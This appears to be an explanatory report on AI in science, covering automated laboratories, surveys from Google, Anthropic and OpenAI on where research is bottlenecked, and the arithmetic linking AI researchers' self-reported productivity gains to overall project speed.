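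Google has tried a similar approach on a wider range of problems. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how Google's Co-Scientist system worked with a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from vapour. Co-Scientist used a Gemini model to adapt growth recipes to the available equipment within minutes, and the laboratory then grew single-layer sheets of three semiconductors, each on the first attempt. Researchers had made all three materials before, so the system saved trial runs rather than discovering anything new. That is still useful, because each failed run takes up reactor time.

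The same system designed a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of very thin conductive materials. The product was layered and resembled the target in important ways, but the team needs further experiments to confirm its atomic structure, a caution that seems wise after A-Lab. In biology, Co-Scientist predicted how colonies of engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. Such predictions could replace some experiments, but only for bacteria and conditions similar to those in the system's training data.

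### Experiments that robots can't yet do

These successes all used equipment that people had set up for a particular kind of experiment. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that existing self-driving laboratories can run only the procedures they were built for, and that adapting one to a new experiment takes a lot of manual engineering. They regard this inflexibility as the bottleneck in scaling up discovery. If adapting a laboratory takes six months and running the experiment takes a week, a robot ten times as fast would barely shorten the total time.

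Bai and colleagues have built an AI system that tries to do this engineering. Given a scientific goal, it plans the layout of the laboratory, simulates it, and develops the skills the robots need. They tested the whole process on a real experiment that made quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. This one demonstration is still little evidence that the approach works for many kinds of experiment. If it does, more AI labour would directly increase the supply of experiments, and the two inputs would be less separate than the growth models assume.

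Ordinary laboratory equipment is part of what makes physical experiments hard to automate. In *LabApprentice* (2026), a robot arm works at a bench where the hot plate has knobs and a display but no computer connection. An AI agent writes programs for the arm and saves working ones for later experiments. A person at the bench still answers the agent's requests for help.

Automated experiments can also fail unexpectedly, such as when a robot drops a tube or a chemical spoils. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes robust recovery from such faults as immature. An automated laboratory also has to work out whether an experiment failed because the hypothesis was wrong or because the procedure was flawed. If it gets this wrong, it may abandon a good idea after one bad batch of chemicals.

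The hardest experiments to automate are those that need a new kind of measurement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) finds that all existing AI scientists can choose only among limited classes of experiment. Adam, a robot that studied yeast in the 2000s, could vary which strains and nutrients it tested but couldn't invent another way to study a gene. A modern language model can easily propose a new method, but someone may then have to build the instrument, and breed the mice or find the patients.

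## Surveys of scientists and AI researchers

Surveys reach more ordinary researchers than case reports, which come from the few laboratories with notable results. These researchers usually know what is delaying their work, though they may misjudge how much AI has helped them. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all sell the tools they studied, each published a large study of scientists between September and November 2026.

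### Where scientists say their research is stuck

The broadest of the studies is *AI in Science: Early Insights*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and other institutions. They surveyed 637 American and British scientists, analysed about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Google's Gemini, and catalogued 2,690 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather. According to DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), 47% of the scientists use AI daily and another 31% weekly. Nearly three-quarters said it saves them time, on average 6.9 hours a week.

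Most of this time goes back into research, including about a fifth (1.4 of 6.9 hours) into running experiments and collecting data. In many fields, scientists already spent nearly eight hours a week on such work, so this would add about 17%. AI that only reads and writes can therefore lead to more experiments, provided the laboratory is short of staff time rather than instruments.

The table gives the main answers about what limits research.

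| Answer | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Main bottleneck has moved downstream in the past two years | 44% |
| Backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main limit | 24% |
| The same, in physical sciences and engineering only | 30% |
| Checking AI's output takes over a tenth of the time saved | 89% of those who save time |
| Checking takes over a quarter of the time saved | 46% of those who save time |

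Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that "downstream" means towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Scientists chose experiments and data collection as the main limit more often than any other answer, but only a quarter chose it. More than half didn't report a downstream shift. The survey therefore suggests that a large minority of scientists lack the capacity to test all their ideas, which is a milder claim than the article's headline, that AI is giving scientists more ideas than they can test.

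Physical scientists and engineers named experiments only six percentage points more often than the whole sample did, a surprisingly small difference that could be due to chance if they made up less than about a quarter of the respondents. The physical science and engineering category presumably also includes people who work mainly with simulations. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that computational fields can test ideas entirely on a computer but still face limits on compute, good data and benchmarks.

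Checking AI's output takes the largest share of the saved time in health and life sciences. A biologist may have to make a protein to test a prediction about it, in which case checking the output means running the experiment. If the 6.9 hours saved include time spent checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it keeps about 5.2 hours.

The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall notes. Random error on the 44% is about four points, but the error from an unrepresentative sample could be much larger. The answers also depend on scientists' memory of how their work has changed. They don't isolate the effect of AI, since a laboratory's backlog would also grow if it lost a grant or a technician.

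AI may also be changing which questions scientists ask. Over 60% said it had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, yet nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects. Fewer than 30% had become more willing to explore risky, unknown areas. This change could lead surveys to understate the shortage of experiments, because a chemist who switches to a question that existing data can answer no longer has to wait for a laboratory and would not name experiments as the main limit.

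About 360,000 of the exchanges with Gemini, a general-purpose model, probably concerned real research, and some 42% of these were about quantitative analysis and modelling. The specialised models mostly make predictions and run simulations within one field. Codreanu and colleagues describe the two kinds of AI as complements because their tasks overlap little. The small overlap suggests that neither currently replaces the other, but it doesn't show how strongly they depend on each other.

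### How good the waiting hypotheses are

A growing backlog matters only if the untested ideas are worth testing, and the survey did not measure their quality. Codreanu suspects that many are at least plausible, since scientists bothered to put them in a queue, but a scientist might also keep a long list of ideas because doing so takes no effort.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses related to their own papers for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true. Some of the hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI. People who have just studied a question are probably better judges of hypotheses about it than most people, but their ratings of the AI's ideas are still opinions until someone runs the experiments.

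Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers. It concludes that AI agents make ideas and candidate solutions abundant, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions, although Thang Luong, who led work on one of the company's mathematical agents, expects "proof indigestion" there as results arrive faster than reviewers can check them.

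The essay also says that most scientists had no shortage of ideas before AI, and that many already struggled to get enough time in experimental facilities. If so, the shortage of experimental testing partly predates AI, and the scarce kind of thinking was deciding which ideas to pursue.

Two of the essay's examples concern hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist system. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues had taken most of a decade to work out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics, but had not published the answer. Within two days, Co-Scientist proposed five explanations and ranked theirs first. According to the essay, having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. They would still have needed experiments to confirm that the first explanation was the right one.

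In the other case, Gary Peltz of Stanford was looking for existing drugs to treat scarring of the liver. Neither of the two drugs Peltz picked helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's three did. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if both sides had picked at random, the two drugs that worked would both be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

The people interviewed build these systems, so their optimism about the ideas needs outside confirmation. Their view that testing is the harder problem is more credible, because it is less flattering to their products. Google DeepMind is also acting on this view. It runs a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce. The essay recommends that governments fund automated laboratories and rent out bench time in existing facilities.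 The American government has started to do this. DeepTech深科技 reports that the National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a remotely controlled laboratory that should make and measure over 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day.

### What scientists use AI for

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. The figures below compare how scientists divide their research time with how they divide their use of Claude and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They come from Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026).

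| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who considered generating ideas and gathering data the most important parts of research, but the session records show relatively little use of Claude for either. Scientists hardly used Claude for the 20% of tasks that a language model rated hardest for AI, which include most physical work. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model also sorted the sessions, and it assigned the right task in only 69% of test cases. Still, only very lopsided errors could explain a gap as large as the one for data gathering.

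In the study's scenarios for statistics and computer science, AI's current abilities could roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical step could raise it up to 15- or 16-fold. The study presents these figures as consequences of its assumptions rather than forecasts. In the simplest case, where the physical steps take as long as before, a 15-fold limit means that they make up only about 7% of the work. Few laboratory sciences could have such a small share of physical work.

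*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, covers 1,819 scientists in a programme that gives academics access to ChatGPT, 251 of whom answered a survey. Respondents estimated that the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Their estimates were nearly three times as long for coding and two for developing ideas, according to a Chinese news report by Xu, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026). About 45% said the time they spend checking and correcting answers limits AI's value.

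Respondents also chose up to three factors that hold back their research. Some 52% chose a shortage of time or staff, 44% a shortage of funding, and 26% difficulty in validating or reproducing results. Scientists who believed AI had almost doubled their speed therefore still cited a shortage of human work most often. This is evidence against a complete shift of the bottleneck from people to experiments, although staff time includes time spent on experiments, and funding can pay for people or equipment.

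These scientists had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then agreed to answer questions about AI, so they are probably more enthusiastic about it than most. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts their estimates. He told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse. METR's trial, in which programmers felt faster while AI was slowing them down, is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

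### AI researchers' estimates of their own speed

AI researchers report even larger gains. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that in February 2026 the median estimate among Anthropic's researchers was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released about two months later, the average estimate was four times as productive. Todd accepts that the gains are growing quickly but doubts they are that large, because the survey was informal and biased towards the people who use AI the most.

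Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether AI could replace a junior colleague. One thought that Mythos Preview could already do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody thought this was possible with Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that further discussion with the respondents would lower the numbers for Mythos.

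METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February risk report as evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", in a survey of 18 people where each answer accounted for 5.6 percentage points.

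METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it can replace anyone. A survey about replacing junior staff could easily miss this speedup and so underestimate AI's effect on research, even if its respondents overestimate their own productivity.

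### Why a large personal gain can be a small gain for the project

Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain in its researchers' productivity would less than double the overall rate of AI progress. Such a gap can arise even if researchers report their gains accurately. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which a researcher spends 30 on coding and writing. If AI makes these tasks ten times as fast, they take three days and the whole project takes 73, so a tenfold gain on these tasks shortens the project by only 27%. Even if the coding and writing took no time, the project would be only 30% shorter.

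By the same arithmetic, a fourfold gain that applies to less than two-thirds of a project's time makes the project less than twice as fast. The staff estimates are therefore compatible with the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR later measured in Anthropic's benchmark results, though they don't explain it.

Questions about the whole project can also give inflated answers. If coding and writing become so easy that the researcher does three times as much of them, adding extra analyses and checks, this work might now take nine days and the whole project 79. The same work would have taken 160 days without AI, so the researcher can truthfully say it would take twice as long. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the extra analyses and finished in 100 days. If the extra analyses are worth the time they take, the true gain is somewhere between 1.4 and 2 times. The scientists in OpenAI's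 survey were answering this kind of question when they gave their estimate of 1.9.

AI can also speed up research by helping scientists with their other work, such as teaching and reviewing. Anthropic's study uses an estimate that scientists spend 63% of their working time on this other work. If AI halved that time and scientists spent the savings on research, they would have 1.9 times as many hours for it. The extra time would help a great deal in a field that is short of people, but very little in a laboratory where everyone is already waiting for the same microscope.

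The 27% applies to the length of one project. A researcher with enough equipment could also use the time saved to run more projects in parallel, but scientists with growing backlogs probably lack the equipment or the staff to run it.
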